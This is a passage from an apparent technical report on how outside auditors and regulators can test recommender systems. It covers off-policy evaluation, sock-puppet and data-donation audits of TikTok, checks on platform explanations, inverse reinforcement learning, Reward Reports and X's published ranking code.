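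A simpler experiment with handwritten digits shows why. An agent earns 1 point for naming the digit in an image correctly and nothing for a mistake. Both types of agent learned the task in about the same time, but for most of training the policy-optimisation agent never answered 2, 7 or 8. When it names a digit correctly, the update makes that answer more likely for every image and the other answers less likely. A wrong answer leads to no update. Answers that earn points early on therefore become more common at the expense of the rest. Q-learning adjusts only its estimate for the answer it gave, so rewarding one answer doesn't lower its estimates for the others.

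If a video app's policy had nearly stopped playing birdwatching clips in this way, its log would contain very little evidence of who might enjoy them. Q-learning doesn't necessarily solve this problem for an auditor. In the digit experiment, the Q-learning agent always gave its top-rated answer for each image, so its answers varied only from image to image. An app that worked like this might play every clip to someone while giving each user only one option in any given state. Off-policy evaluation needs several options with known probabilities in the same state.

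Dereventsov and colleagues tested only bandit problems and left out entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards a policy for spreading out its choices. The finding is a good reason to check the recorded probabilities, but it isn't evidence that any particular platform's policy has narrowed.

### Randomising on purpose

A platform can make its logs more useful by making some of its choices at random. At MSN, the Decision Service picked a story at random for 33% of requests. This was practical because editors had already narrowed the choice to a few dozen articles. If a video app did the same with a million clips, each clip would have about a one in three million chance of being randomly picked for a given request.

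Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a similar problem with 10,000 items. The policy they wanted to evaluate chose among the ten best items with equal probability. They compared a log from a policy that chose the same way among all 10,000 items with a log from one that chose the same way among the ten ranked highest by noisy estimates. A thousand records from the second log gave about as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from the first. A thousand records from the first log include one of the ten best items only once on average. Each such record has a weight of 1,000, so a single success moves the estimate from 0 to 1.

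The narrower log can fail badly if it leaves out items that the new policy would choose. Douglas and colleagues show that when a platform knows nothing about the policies it will later evaluate or the rewards, choosing uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case. If it knows both, it should choose each item in proportion to

$$\pi(a \mid s)\,\sqrt{\mu(a,s)}$$

where μ is the probability that the user responds well to the item. Between these extremes, they recommend policies that favour promising items but still give others a chance.

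An auditor may want to test choices that the company doesn't plan to make, such as avoiding cooking clips for a week after one press of "not interested". A log designed to compare the company's next few models could contain too few of those choices to be useful. The results also assume one recommendation at a time with an immediate reward, so they don't cover policies with long horizons.

### Policies that the platform has replaced

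At MSN, a new version of the policy went live every five minutes. If a user complained about a story a month after seeing it, the platform would have replaced the policy about 8,600 times since then. The Decision Service saves each version under its ID and records the order in which the policy learned from past events, so engineers can retrace how each version came about. Agarwal and colleagues had not yet evaluated this process with training spread across several machines, which a large video platform would probably need.

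A full replay needs the policy, encoder, retrieval models, fusion weights and filtering rules as they were when the decision was made. A platform that can't keep all this for every request could keep it for a random sample, which would let an auditor study general patterns, such as how often the late hour decides the choice. But if the platform kept one request in a thousand, it would have a 99.9% chance of lacking the full record behind any given complaint.

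### Signals that the platform never logged

If a press of "not interested" never entered the logs, neither replay nor off-policy evaluation can test it. Starting to record the signal for some users, even if the current policy doesn't receive it, partly solves this. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* recommends this kind of extra logging to test new inputs offline.

Suppose the app has 10 million users and starts recording presses for 1% of them. If 3% of that group use the button, the log will include 3,000 people who press it. Engineers could use part of the log to train a policy that takes the presses as input, then evaluate it on the rest. The recorded probabilities would still be correct, because the current policy made its choices without the presses.

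The log also has to include what happened when the app played something else to people who had rejected a cooking clip. If it almost always plays them more cooking, the few exceptions will have enormous weights, as the birdwatching clip did. Recording helps only from the day it starts, so it can't establish whether last month's presses would have changed anything.

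## Inferring reasons from outside the platform

Researchers outside a platform can't replay a recorded decision, but they can run test accounts and compare what the platform recommends to each, or ask real users to share their histories. Both methods show how recommendations vary with what people do, but researchers still have to infer the reason, and several reasons may fit the same feed.

### Sock-puppet audits

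A sock-puppet audit tests a signal by comparing accounts that send it with accounts that don't. For example, to test whether likes affect recommendations on a video app, an auditor could create two accounts in the same city on the same day and have both watch every clip to the end, but have only one like the cooking clips. If that account then gets more cooking clips than the other, the likes may be the cause.

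An auditor can't be sure from one comparison that a difference between two accounts' feeds is an effect of what she changed, because identical accounts also receive different feeds. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman ran 11 control scenarios for *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022). Neither account in a pair interacted with its feed, yet about two thirds of the posts differed between the two. An auditor therefore needs to measure how much the feeds of identical accounts ordinarily differ before she can call any other difference an effect.

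The accounts also have to match in everything except the signal under test. Pressing "not interested" may end a clip early, so the account also sends a short watch time, and either signal could change the feed. Kaplan and colleagues solved part of this problem by cloning TikTok accounts so that they started from the same viewing history. To check the cloning, they copied one account four times and fetched the next 200 videos for all five, using a server address that returns videos without registering them as watched or skipped. The copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

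### Which actions change a TikTok feed

Boeker and Urman concluded that following a creator changed the feed most, watching a video for longer came second, and liking it came a close third. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated much of this work in January and February 2025 and found a different order.

In each scenario, a control account and a test account used TikTok's website for four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. Depending on the scenario, the test account watched some videos for longer, liked some or followed some creators. The researchers chose which videos to watch for longer or like either at random or by using a list of hashtags about subjects such as food, games and pets.

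This time, watching had the strongest effect. Playing a matching video four times clearly increased the share of similar videos, while playing it twice had only slightly more effect than playing it once. Liking matching videos lowered their share of the feed at first, but later raised it above the share that watching produced. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok responds to likes by first trying out a wider range of topics.

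A simpler possible explanation is that the recommender never received the likes. After the experiment, the researchers used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of the accounts. The viewing histories were almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people had used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. The experiment therefore can't establish that TikTok gives a like less weight than watch time.

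The ranking of actions is uncertain for other reasons too. Most scenarios used only one pair of accounts, and watching changed the similarity between the two feeds by only about 1% to 2%. TikTok also banned 5 of the accounts near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. A platform that suspects an account is a bot may give it a different feed from the one a person would get.

The choice of similarity measure also affected how much location appeared to matter. By a strict measure, the proportion of hashtags that two videos share, feeds from most other countries were about a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to each other. A looser measure counted two videos as similar if any hashtag in one matched or formed part of a hashtag in the other, as "cat" does in "cutecat". By that measure, similarity was around 65% across countries and 80% to 90% within the United States.

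### Donated histories

Data donation avoids the problem of artificial accounts. Under EU law, people can request a copy of the data a platform holds about them and pass it on to researchers. To test a signal, researchers compare the recommendations of people who send it often with those of people who rarely do, or compare one person's recommendations before and after she sends it. The researchers don't assign the signal at random, so other differences between the people, or between the two times, may explain the result.

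In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the histories of 347 TikTok users and analysed the first 1,000 recommendations for 220 of them. They labelled a video as personalised if it resembled something earlier in the user's history, for example by sharing a hashtag with a recently liked video. They compared 40 users with highly personalised feeds with 40 whose feeds were much less personalised. Users with highly personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, against 3% in the other group, and 30% of their videos came from creators they followed, against 2%. The difference in watch time was smaller (93% of each video's length against 84%). Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that follows and likes were the main drivers of personalisation.

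This conclusion is partly circular, because the researchers used likes and follows to decide which videos were personalised. Imagine two people with identical feeds in which one video in ten is about cats. The first likes a cat video, so the method can label the next cat videos as personalised. The second never likes anything, so the method can label fewer of the same videos. The first person's feed gets a higher score even if TikTok ignores likes. People may also like more videos because their feed already suits them.

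Donated histories are better for studying timing. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed donated TikTok histories covering 2.65 million videos. It compared the videos' content using a vision-language model, which processes images and sound as well as text, because hashtags can mislead. Of two videos tagged "reddye", one was about hair colour and the other about food colouring. Contrary to what many users believe, recommendations did not reflect people's most recent actions. Likes could still affect later recommendations if TikTok updates its summary of a user's tastes hours afterwards, because a comparison with the next few videos would miss the effect.

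The same researchers also ran an experiment with 68 users. Each had two ten-minute sessions on TikTok, and in one of them a browser extension secretly hid a small, random selection of the recommended videos. People had a worse experience in that session. Like Mozilla's study of YouTube, the experiment combined real users with random assignment. However, it measured how recommendations affect people, so it can't show which signals TikTok used to choose the videos.

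### AuditAgent

Sock puppets need a lot of maintenance. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on their audit, partly because changes to TikTok's web pages kept breaking their scripts. *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) proposes replacing scripts with agents that use large language models to operate an app through its screen.

The auditor first demonstrates basic actions such as searching and scrolling. For each button or box she uses, the agent learns its position, its appearance and its place in the structure of the page, so that it can find it again after the layout changes. The auditor also gives each agent a set of interests to keep in memory. The agent searches for those topics and likes or skips videos accordingly, which builds up a profile on the platform. It then browses the homepage while the system records every recommendation and every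 choice. A final report covers three risks:

- *Filter bubble.* AuditAgent calculates the rise in recommendations on the agent's topics as a share of all recommendations. If 20 of 200 videos were about food before the agent watched food videos and 60 of 200 were afterwards, the score is 0.2.
- *Unfairness.* The agent watches equal amounts of two topics, such as serious technology and scientific rumours, and AuditAgent measures the gap between their shares of the feed.
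- *Data misuse.* The agent turns personalisation off, and AuditAgent checks whether the mix of topics stays suspiciously similar.

Su and colleagues describe this design but report no experimental results, so there is no evidence yet that the agents behave more like people than scripts do or find problems that scripts miss.

The three scores would also need control accounts. Food may have become more popular everywhere during the test, and the platform may have more videos about technology than about scientific rumours. A person with average tastes could get a similar feed with personalisation on or off. A new account with personalisation off would show how similar the two feeds should be.

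Agents that behave more naturally can also make it harder to isolate a signal. Unlike scripts that follow the same rules, two agents with the same interests may watch different videos. Their accounts then differ in more than the signal under test, so the auditor needs more accounts to average out the extra variation.

### How many recommendations an audit needs

Suppose cooking makes up 20% of a feed, and an auditor wants to detect a fall to 18% after a press of "not interested". The usual formula for the number of recommendations in each group is

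$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real (the test's power). The answer is about 6,000 recommendations per group, or 30 accounts with 200 each.

The formula assumes that every recommendation is independent. In a real feed, an account that gets one cooking clip is more likely to get another, so 200 recommendations to one account carry less information than single recommendations to 200 accounts. If ρ is the correlation between recommendations to the same account, and m is the number per account, the auditor has to multiply n by

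$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With a ρ of only 0.01, this factor is 2.99. She then needs about 18,000 recommendations per group, from 90 accounts. Running each account for longer doesn't help much, because one account can't provide more information than 1/ρ = 100 independent recommendations. She would need at least 60 accounts per group however long they ran.

Kaplan and colleagues combined two accounts with 200 videos each and treated them as 400 independent observations. If ρ, the correlation between videos from the same account, was 0.01, they had the equivalent of about 134 independent observations. Their largest effects, such as the drop in cooking videos after "not interested", would remain significant after this correction. But we can learn little from the 5 of 15 runs in which pressing "not interested" and skipping did not differ significantly. Even with 400 independent videos per group, their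 strict significance test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about as large as 16% against 8%.

### What a null result can mean

If the audit is large enough and the press still has no measurable effect, the signal may never have reached the policy, as may have happened with the likes that Mosnar and colleagues sent through TikTok's website. A data request can help check this. If the press is missing from the user's records, the recommender probably didn't receive it, although the records a platform hands over may be incomplete. If the press is recorded, engineers may still have left it out of the model's inputs.

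Alternatively, the policy may receive the press but be unable to use it to earn more reward. The feed would look the same as if engineers had discarded the press, but the remedy would be different, because restoring a lost input wouldn't help if acting on it earned no more reward.

The policy may also use the press only in rare states. For example, it might respond only after midnight, when 2% of recommendations occur, and then cut cooking's share of recommendations from 20% to 5%. Across the whole day, that share would fall from 20% to 19.7%, and detecting the change would take roughly 280,000 independent recommendations per group. An auditor who tested only after midnight would need about 70 per group, but she would have to know beforehand that the policy responds at that time.

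A positive result also leaves the cause uncertain, because an outside auditor sees only the final list. If cooking disappears after a button press, retrieval may have stopped proposing it, the ranker may have scored it lower, or a filter may have removed it at the end.

### Reachability and stability

An auditor can also ask how much influence users have over their recommendations, whatever the mechanism. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) define measures of this influence in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*. They point out that common metrics, such as the variety of items in a feed, only describe what the recommender currently does. A causal metric needs an intervention, an outcome and a number that summarises the effect. In an audit of likes, for example, these could be the like, the later feed and the change in a topic's share of that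 feed.

*Reachability* is the highest probability of receiving a particular item that a user can bring about by changing her own reactions. Looking k steps ahead, it is

$$\max_{f_1,\dots,f_k} \mathbb{E}\Big[P\big(A_{t+k} = j \mid do(O_t = f_1(A_t)),\, \dots,\, do(O_{t+k-1} = f_k(A_{t+k-1}))\big)\Big]$$

A is the recommendation, O is the user's reaction to it, and j is the item she wants. Each f is a rule for reacting to whatever appears, and *do* means the auditor sets the reaction instead of observing the user's. If the user has a 1% chance of getting a hiking clip now, and the best possible reactions to the next five clips would raise that chance to 4%, her reachability for that clip is 4%.

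*Stability* describes how little other users affect a person's recommendations. Sharma and colleagues measure its opposite, instability, as the largest change in one user's recommendations that another user could cause by reacting differently.

Both measures have a retrospective version. Past reachability keeps the items the user received but changes her reactions to them, then retrains the recommender on the edited history. If a user gets only cat videos but would have gotten more variety by reacting differently, Sharma and colleagues don't count the narrow feed as a violation of her agency. That seems too generous to the platform. The platform chose which videos she could react to, and she may not have known how her reactions would affect her feed.

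| Measure | What changes | Access the definition requires | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future reachability | The user's next k reactions | Control of her account and the resulting probabilities | Estimate it roughly with many copies of an account |
| Past reachability | Her last k reactions | An edited history and a recommender retrained on it | Perhaps imitate the edited history by cloning, but not the retraining |
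| Future instability | Another user's next k reactions | Control of his account and the probabilities for hers | Test pairs of accounts, though one account's effect on a large platform is probably too small to detect |
| Past instability | Another user's last k reactions | His edited history and a retrained recommender | Very little |

Finding the maximum requires a search over possible reactions. With what Sharma and colleagues call white-box access, the auditor can calculate how a small change in the reactions would alter the probability. With black-box access, she tries slightly different reactions and compares the resulting probabilities. Both methods assume that she can intervene on the recommender, and even the black-box method needs probabilities, whereas a sock-puppet auditor sees only the recommended items. If a clip has a one in a thousand chance of appearing, she needs about 100,000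 independent recommendations to estimate that chance with a standard error of 10% of its value, and the search requires many such estimates.

Sharma and colleagues tested the measures on film ratings from MovieLens, using two supervised recommenders. Matrix factorisation gave users more influence over their own recommendations than a recurrent neural network did, but it also gave other users more influence over those recommendations. The black-box search found smaller gains in reachability than the white-box search, and the same instability.

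The paper contradicts itself on whether randomness in the recommender helps users reach new items. Its plots show much larger proportional gains for the less random system, sometimes around a thousandfold, but it concludes that randomness increases reachability. Proportional gains are also a poor guide to what a user would notice, since a thousandfold gain could mean that an item's chance of being recommended rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

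Le (2025) describes AutoLike, which uses reinforcement learning on a live TikTok feed to find interactions, such as likes, that push recommendations towards a chosen topic or sentiment. Le tested its ability to identify content on nine topics and ran eight experiments on steering the feed. If this kind of search succeeds, the auditor knows that a user could steer the feed at least that far, but a search that fails may have missed better interactions.

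### Checking TikTok's own explanations

Some platforms give users a reason for each recommendation, which an auditor can check as a claim. According to a TikTok announcement quoted in *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, the company ranks videos by a combination of factors based on activity in the app and adjusts for what people say doesn't interest them. Pixel Envy called TikTok's new explanations a good but limited step.

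Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used sock puppet accounts to check TikTok's stated reasons for recommending videos, because they knew exactly what each account had done. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented on anything.

That reason was false, though the error doesn't show that TikTok meant to mislead anyone. Engineers may have written one message to cover several kinds of activity. Mousavi and colleagues also found that the notices always included some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country. Such a reason can be true and still explain little, since it applies equally to many videos the user wasn't shown.

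Comparing notices with an account's history catches only the most obvious errors. If a TikTok notice says a video was recommended because the user commented on similar videos, one such comment is enough for the notice to pass the check, even if the recommender ignores comments. To find out whether comments affect recommendations, an auditor has to compare accounts that comment with matched accounts that don't.

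### False reasons that fit the facts

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and lies about why. They prove that a service can still hide its true reasons when it gives each user a single explanation, and they build an attack that conceals a discriminatory feature from the user.

Suppose the video app recommends betting clips to people with cheap phones, and one of them sees the explanation that a clip was recommended because it is popular in his city. He can confirm that it is popular, but he has no way to know that his neighbour with an expensive phone didn't get it. An explanation for one decision only has to fit that decision, and the platform can usually find a respectable reason that does.

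An auditor can expose a false explanation by comparing several decisions. Suppose a platform says it shows a user betting content because it is popular in the user's city. The auditor could run 100 accounts in that city with the same viewing history, half on cheap phones and half on expensive ones. If betting makes up 30% of the feed on cheap phones and 5% on expensive ones, popularity in the city can't be the full explanation.

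The platform could still reply that popularity was one factor among many. The auditor can only refute a definite explanation, such as "you would not have got this clip if you hadn't finished a baking clip yesterday". She can test that on copies of the account with and without the baking clip, repeating the test to allow for randomness.

An auditor who uses test accounts to check a platform's explanations has to think of varying the right thing. If phone model affects the recommendations but all her accounts run on the same one, her tests won't expose an explanation that falsely credits something else. A platform that recognises test accounts could also give them feeds that match its explanations.

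### Can behaviour reveal the objective?

A regulator may care less about one clip than about what the company trained the policy to maximise. An auditor can try to infer this from behaviour using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts with a record of states and the actions taken in them. An algorithm proposes a reward, calculates the best policy for it, and adjusts the reward until the policy matches the record.

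The trouble is that many rewards can match the same record. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of them. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for the end of a session, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. Each bonus for entering a state is cancelled by a deduction for leaving it. Over a whole session, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state. That amount is the same whatever the app plays, so the best policy doesn't change.

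Return to the user who would watch either clip A for 60 seconds, or clip B and two more clips for 40 seconds each. One company rewards only watch time. Another also sets Φ to 50 whenever the user is "hooked", which she is after clip B until she closes the app. With γ at 1, the rewards are:

| Choice | Watch time only | With the "hooked" term |
|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 60 | 60 |
| Clip B, first clip | 40 | 40 + 50 = 90 |
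| Second clip | 40 | 40 + 50 − 50 = 40 |
| Third clip | 40 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Clip B, total | 120 | 120 |

Both companies' policies should play clip B. An auditor who could watch every session still couldn't tell which company used which reward, although one reward contains a term that would look alarming in a document. But the match holds only if training uses the same γ as the formula. If both companies kept the rewards in the table but trained with γ = 0, the first policy would play A (60 against 40) and the second would play B (90 against 60).

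Behaviour alone can't even establish that a system plans ahead. A supervised ranker that predicts viewing for the rest of the session would score A at 60 and B at 120, so it would also play B. More generally, a policy that maximises only immediate reward makes the same choices as one with a long horizon if its immediate reward equals the other's expected total reward.

### What would narrow the possibilities

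An auditor can rule out some possible rewards by finding situations where those rewards favour different choices. If every clip carries one advert per two minutes, a policy that maximises watch time and a policy that maximises adverts will choose the same clips. The two policies would rank a clip differently if people watched it for longer but it carried fewer adverts. A creator working with the auditor could upload such clips, if the platform lets creators control the adverts.

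Changing how the test accounts behave is less informative about the reward. Suppose an account watches cooking clips to the end without liking any, and the feed fills with cooking. The policy may be maximising watch time, or it may be maximising likes and have learned from millions of other users that people who finish cooking clips usually go on to like some. The auditor has changed the account's state, but not the reward or what the policy learned from other users.

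A change in the reward itself would be more useful. If a platform announces that replies now count for less, an auditor who was already recording feeds can compare recommendations from before and after the change. But she would need to separate its effect from that of anything else that changed at the time, such as the news or other parts of the recommender.

The audits of TikTok and YouTube by Mozilla, Kaplan and colleagues, and Mosnar and colleagues measured how feeds respond to users, but didn't try to infer the reward behind the recommendations. AutoLike uses reinforcement learning to steer a live TikTok feed, but the auditor chose its reward, and it doesn't estimate the one behind TikTok's recommendations.

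Inference becomes much more practical if the auditor already knows the form of the reward. Suppose the company discloses that its policy maximises minutes watched plus w for each like, but keeps w secret. One night the app plays a bread clip that leads to 22 minutes and 0.1 likes on average, when it could have played a football clip that leads to 20 minutes and 0.5 likes. If the policy always makes the best choice, then

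$$22 + 0.1w > 20 + 0.5w$$

so w is less than 5. On another night, it plays a comedy clip worth 10 minutes and 0.8 likes instead of a news clip worth 12 minutes and 0.2 likes, so w is more than about 3.3. After two choices, the auditor knows that the company values a like at somewhere between 3.3 and 5 minutes of viewing.

This calculation requires the averages for both clips and certainty that the policy could have played either. An outside auditor cannot see the averages or the rejected clip. If the retrieval stage never passes hiking clips to the policy, she could easily conclude that the reward penalises hiking, when the policy had no hiking clips to select from.

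## Documentation, published code and legal access

A platform can give outside auditors much of what they lack by documenting its design choices, publishing its code or opening its records. EU law now requires the largest platforms to do some of this.

### Reward Reports

The researchers who defined information pruning also proposed that designers keep a written record of such choices. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues turned this proposal into a six-section template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which they revised in 2023. The right-hand column applies each section to a discarded signal.

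| Section | What the designers record | What it could reveal about a discarded signal |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Who can answer questions about the signal |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the horizon, the metrics in the reward and the metrics the team only monitors | Whether the signal counts towards the reward |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system and how they can contest its decisions | Which users relied on the signal |
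| Implementation | The reward formula, states, actions, algorithm and flow of data | Whether the team discards the signal, and why |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after deployment | How the system behaves with and without the signal |
| System maintenance | Review dates, events that trigger an early review, and a changelog | What would make the team reconsider |

Reward Reports differ from model cards, a common form of AI documentation that describes how one trained model performs at one point in time. A team could issue a new card after every update without explaining why it chose a learning algorithm, what it expected to happen or what evidence would change its mind. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) adds that cards work poorly for systems with many parts, such as BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot whose safety classifiers depend on each other and on user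 feedback. A card for each classifier wouldn't explain how the whole chatbot fails. A recommender with separate retrieval and ranking models has the same problem.

The template includes a changelog because a system's effects change after deployment. Retraining changes the policy, and people outside the system adapt to it, as video makers did when they put celebrity faces in thumbnails. Designers can't predict all these changes, so a report written at launch will eventually be out of date.

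An illustrative report about a traffic controller near a California freeway exit shows how the changelog might help. In April, officials notice that the controller slows traffic around diesel vehicles. They start monitoring diesel traffic but don't change the reward, because nobody has complained and accidents haven't increased. In June, residents of a nearby city complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. The officials check the changelog, find the April entry and trace the complaints to the controller.

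### The MovieLens example

Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report for MovieLens, the film recommendation site behind the datasets in earlier sections. MovieLens uses supervised learning and considers only the next page of films, but they argue that repeated retraining makes it reasonable to document as if it were a reinforcement learning system. Its equivalent of a reward is

$$0.9 \cdot \mathrm{rank}(\hat{r}_{ui}) + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{rank}(p_i)$$

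where r̂ is the rating that the model expects user u to give film i, and p is the number of ratings the film received in the past 10 days. The rank function puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. A film with 0.95 for expected rating and 0.20 for popularity scores 0.875, while one with 0.90 and 0.80 scores 0.89 and appears first. Before version 4.0, in November 2014, MovieLens ignored popularity and would have reversed the order. A reader of the report can therefore learn the objective and when it changed.

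The report also describes several signals that MovieLens excluded or recorded only coarsely. The team monitors how often people log in but doesn't optimise for it. Until 2003, users could give only whole stars, and half stars were the most popular request in a survey. The site records when someone enters a rating, not when they watched the film, which makes it harder to tell whether a recommendation influenced them.

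One of the better-documented changes concerns new users. MovieLens used to require 15 ratings before it recommended anything. This took people an average of 6.8 minutes, and 12.6% never finished, so the team switched to asking about groups of films. Other entries are much less detailed. The one for January 2012 names the new recommendation software but not the reason for the switch.

Gilbert and colleagues based their Reward Report for MovieLens on a published history of the system, and they prepared the one for BlenderBot 3 with help from Meta's team. The two reports show what a Reward Report can contain, but they aren't evidence that a company would keep one up to date on its own. Mehta and colleagues, who include one of the template's creators, say the template also doesn't track performance over time well enough. They suggest adding standard metrics and a way to sort user feedback.

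The template has no separate field for a discarded signal, so the information would be spread over several sections. For the video app, an entry on the "not interested" button could look like this invented one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Log presses for 90 days, but leave them out of the state and the reward |
| Alternatives considered | Add presses to the state; subtract 3 minutes from the reward for each press; block the topic for a week |
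| Evidence | Adding presses to the state changed watch time per session by less than 0.1% in a two-week test |
| Reason | The gain was too small to justify another input |
| People who might lose out | The 3% of users who press the button, whose results the team did not examine separately |
| What would reopen the decision | A horizon longer than one session, or more than 5% of presses followed by a clip on the same topic within a day |

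With this entry, an auditor wouldn't have to search all six places where a press can lose its effect. She could also see that the evidence has a weakness, because the test averaged over all users instead of looking at the 3% who press the button. The longer horizon is a sensible trigger for the same reason as in the regret example.

The entry is still only the company's account, and she would need the test results to check it. The template also works best for decisions people know they are making. If truncation removes a press, the team may never have discussed removing it.

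### What X published

X has released more of its recommender's code than any other large social network, so it is a good test of how much auditors can learn from published code. X's ranker is supervised, so this evidence doesn't come from a reinforcement learning policy.

Twitter, now X, first released its recommendation code in March 2023. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by New York University's research centre CSMaP, the release lacked key parameters, model weights and data. One file did include the weights of different reactions, but these were easy to misread. CSMaP valued a reply at 27 retweets, whereas by the weights that Li and Gao used, a reply was worth 27 likes but only 13.5 retweets.

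After a large update in September 2025, X published a rewritten system in a new repository on January 20, 2026. Its ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, adapted from xAI's Grok-1. In the documentation for *x-algorithm*, xAI claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system".

A hand-engineered feature is a model input that engineers calculate with their own rule, such as a reputation score for each author. The new ranker instead learns from a user's history of likes, replies and other actions. Even if the claim about hand-engineered features is true, it covers only the model's inputs. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, found many rules elsewhere in the code. The system still lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow,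 and removes posts that are too old or contain muted words. It also combines 15 predicted reactions using a separate set of weights.

One of the 15 actions the model predicts is a press of "not interested", and its weight is negative. An auditor can therefore establish from the code that a post loses points if the model predicts that the user will reject it. It is less clear whether the model's inputs include the user's earlier presses, which is what someone who pressed the button yesterday would want to know.

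X's January release left out the values of the weights, the trained model, the training data and the ranking of adverts. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said outsiders couldn't use it for auditing. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased too. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

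These criticisms are fair, but Lazzaroni's comparison with the older system is not quite right. The 2023 ranker already used predicted reactions, though he described prediction as new and said the 2023 version scored posts by how many likes and replies they had received. The larger change in 2026 was in the model and its inputs.

Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised a new release every four weeks. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (nisalrenuja, 2026) dates the next major update to May 15, almost four months later. A later version of the documentation for xAI's *x-algorithm* lists a source for adverts among the additions. *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026) reported that in July Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let third parties check that it matched the running system.

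On August 13, X released the ranking weights it uses in production, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* on a Russian security news site. These weights cut the value of a reply. The release also included the system that filters problematic content, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*.

According to Antipov, copying a post's link counts for 40 times as much as a like. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking one post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. Measured in likes, these two reactions add 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 to the post's score. Another post, with chances of 10% and 0.5%, gets 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 and ranks higher if everything else is equal. Anyone can now do this calculation with invented chances, but to explain a real recommendation, an auditor needs the chances that the model predicted for that user.

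### Walking backwards through the code

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the September 2025 code, which has about 615,000 lines. Such audits are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms, only one of which inspected source code directly, and that study wasn't about a recommender.

Reading everything would have been impractical, so they started from the finished feed and worked backwards:

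1. They listed the components that X had described as new or important, such as the use of Grok.
2. They entered the code where it assembles the feed and followed the connections to each component.
3. They set aside any code that the current feed never calls.
4. They traced each remaining signal back until they found its origin or reached something missing from the release.
5. They recorded every missing item as a *dead end* and put each component into one of four classes.

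| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible for ranking |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | A factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to a service or model that X hasn't released | Labels that Grok attaches to posts |
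| IV. Opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into retrieval |

One of their examples follows a reply by an author with a paid blue checkmark to a user who doesn't follow that author. The code gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and removes those that are too old or that the user has already seen. An external model then predicts 15 reactions to the reply, and the code adds them up using weights that the release doesn't contain. It multiplies the score by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves 56% of the original score. These two factors are defaults, and X may use different ones.

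The audit found 13 dead ends in the code that produces the feed. Three were missing values, six were models, services or data that the code only calls or refers to, and four were little more than names. The missing values included all 30 ranking weights, each with a default of zero. With those defaults, every post would score zero, so X must have been using other values.

Step 3 mattered because the release still contained old code, with 36 references to parameters that were no longer defined. The current feed never used these references, although they looked like dead ends. One belonged to a rule that had let posts by verified authors skip a check before reaching people who didn't follow those authors. Bekavac and Mayer say that without step 3 they would have reported mechanisms that the new feed no longer ran.

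They also used old versions of the code to trace how X treated paying users. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025, those boosts were gone, but the ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input. The model could have learned to rank such posts higher, rank them lower or ignore the checkmark. To find out, an auditor would have to run the model on matched posts with and without the checkmark.

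X can use Grok to label posts as spam, violent or low quality, among other things, and filters can then remove some of those posts. The release doesn't define the labels. Even with Grok's instructions and trained model, an auditor could run the same post again and get a different label, so she would need the label that X stored when it made the decision.

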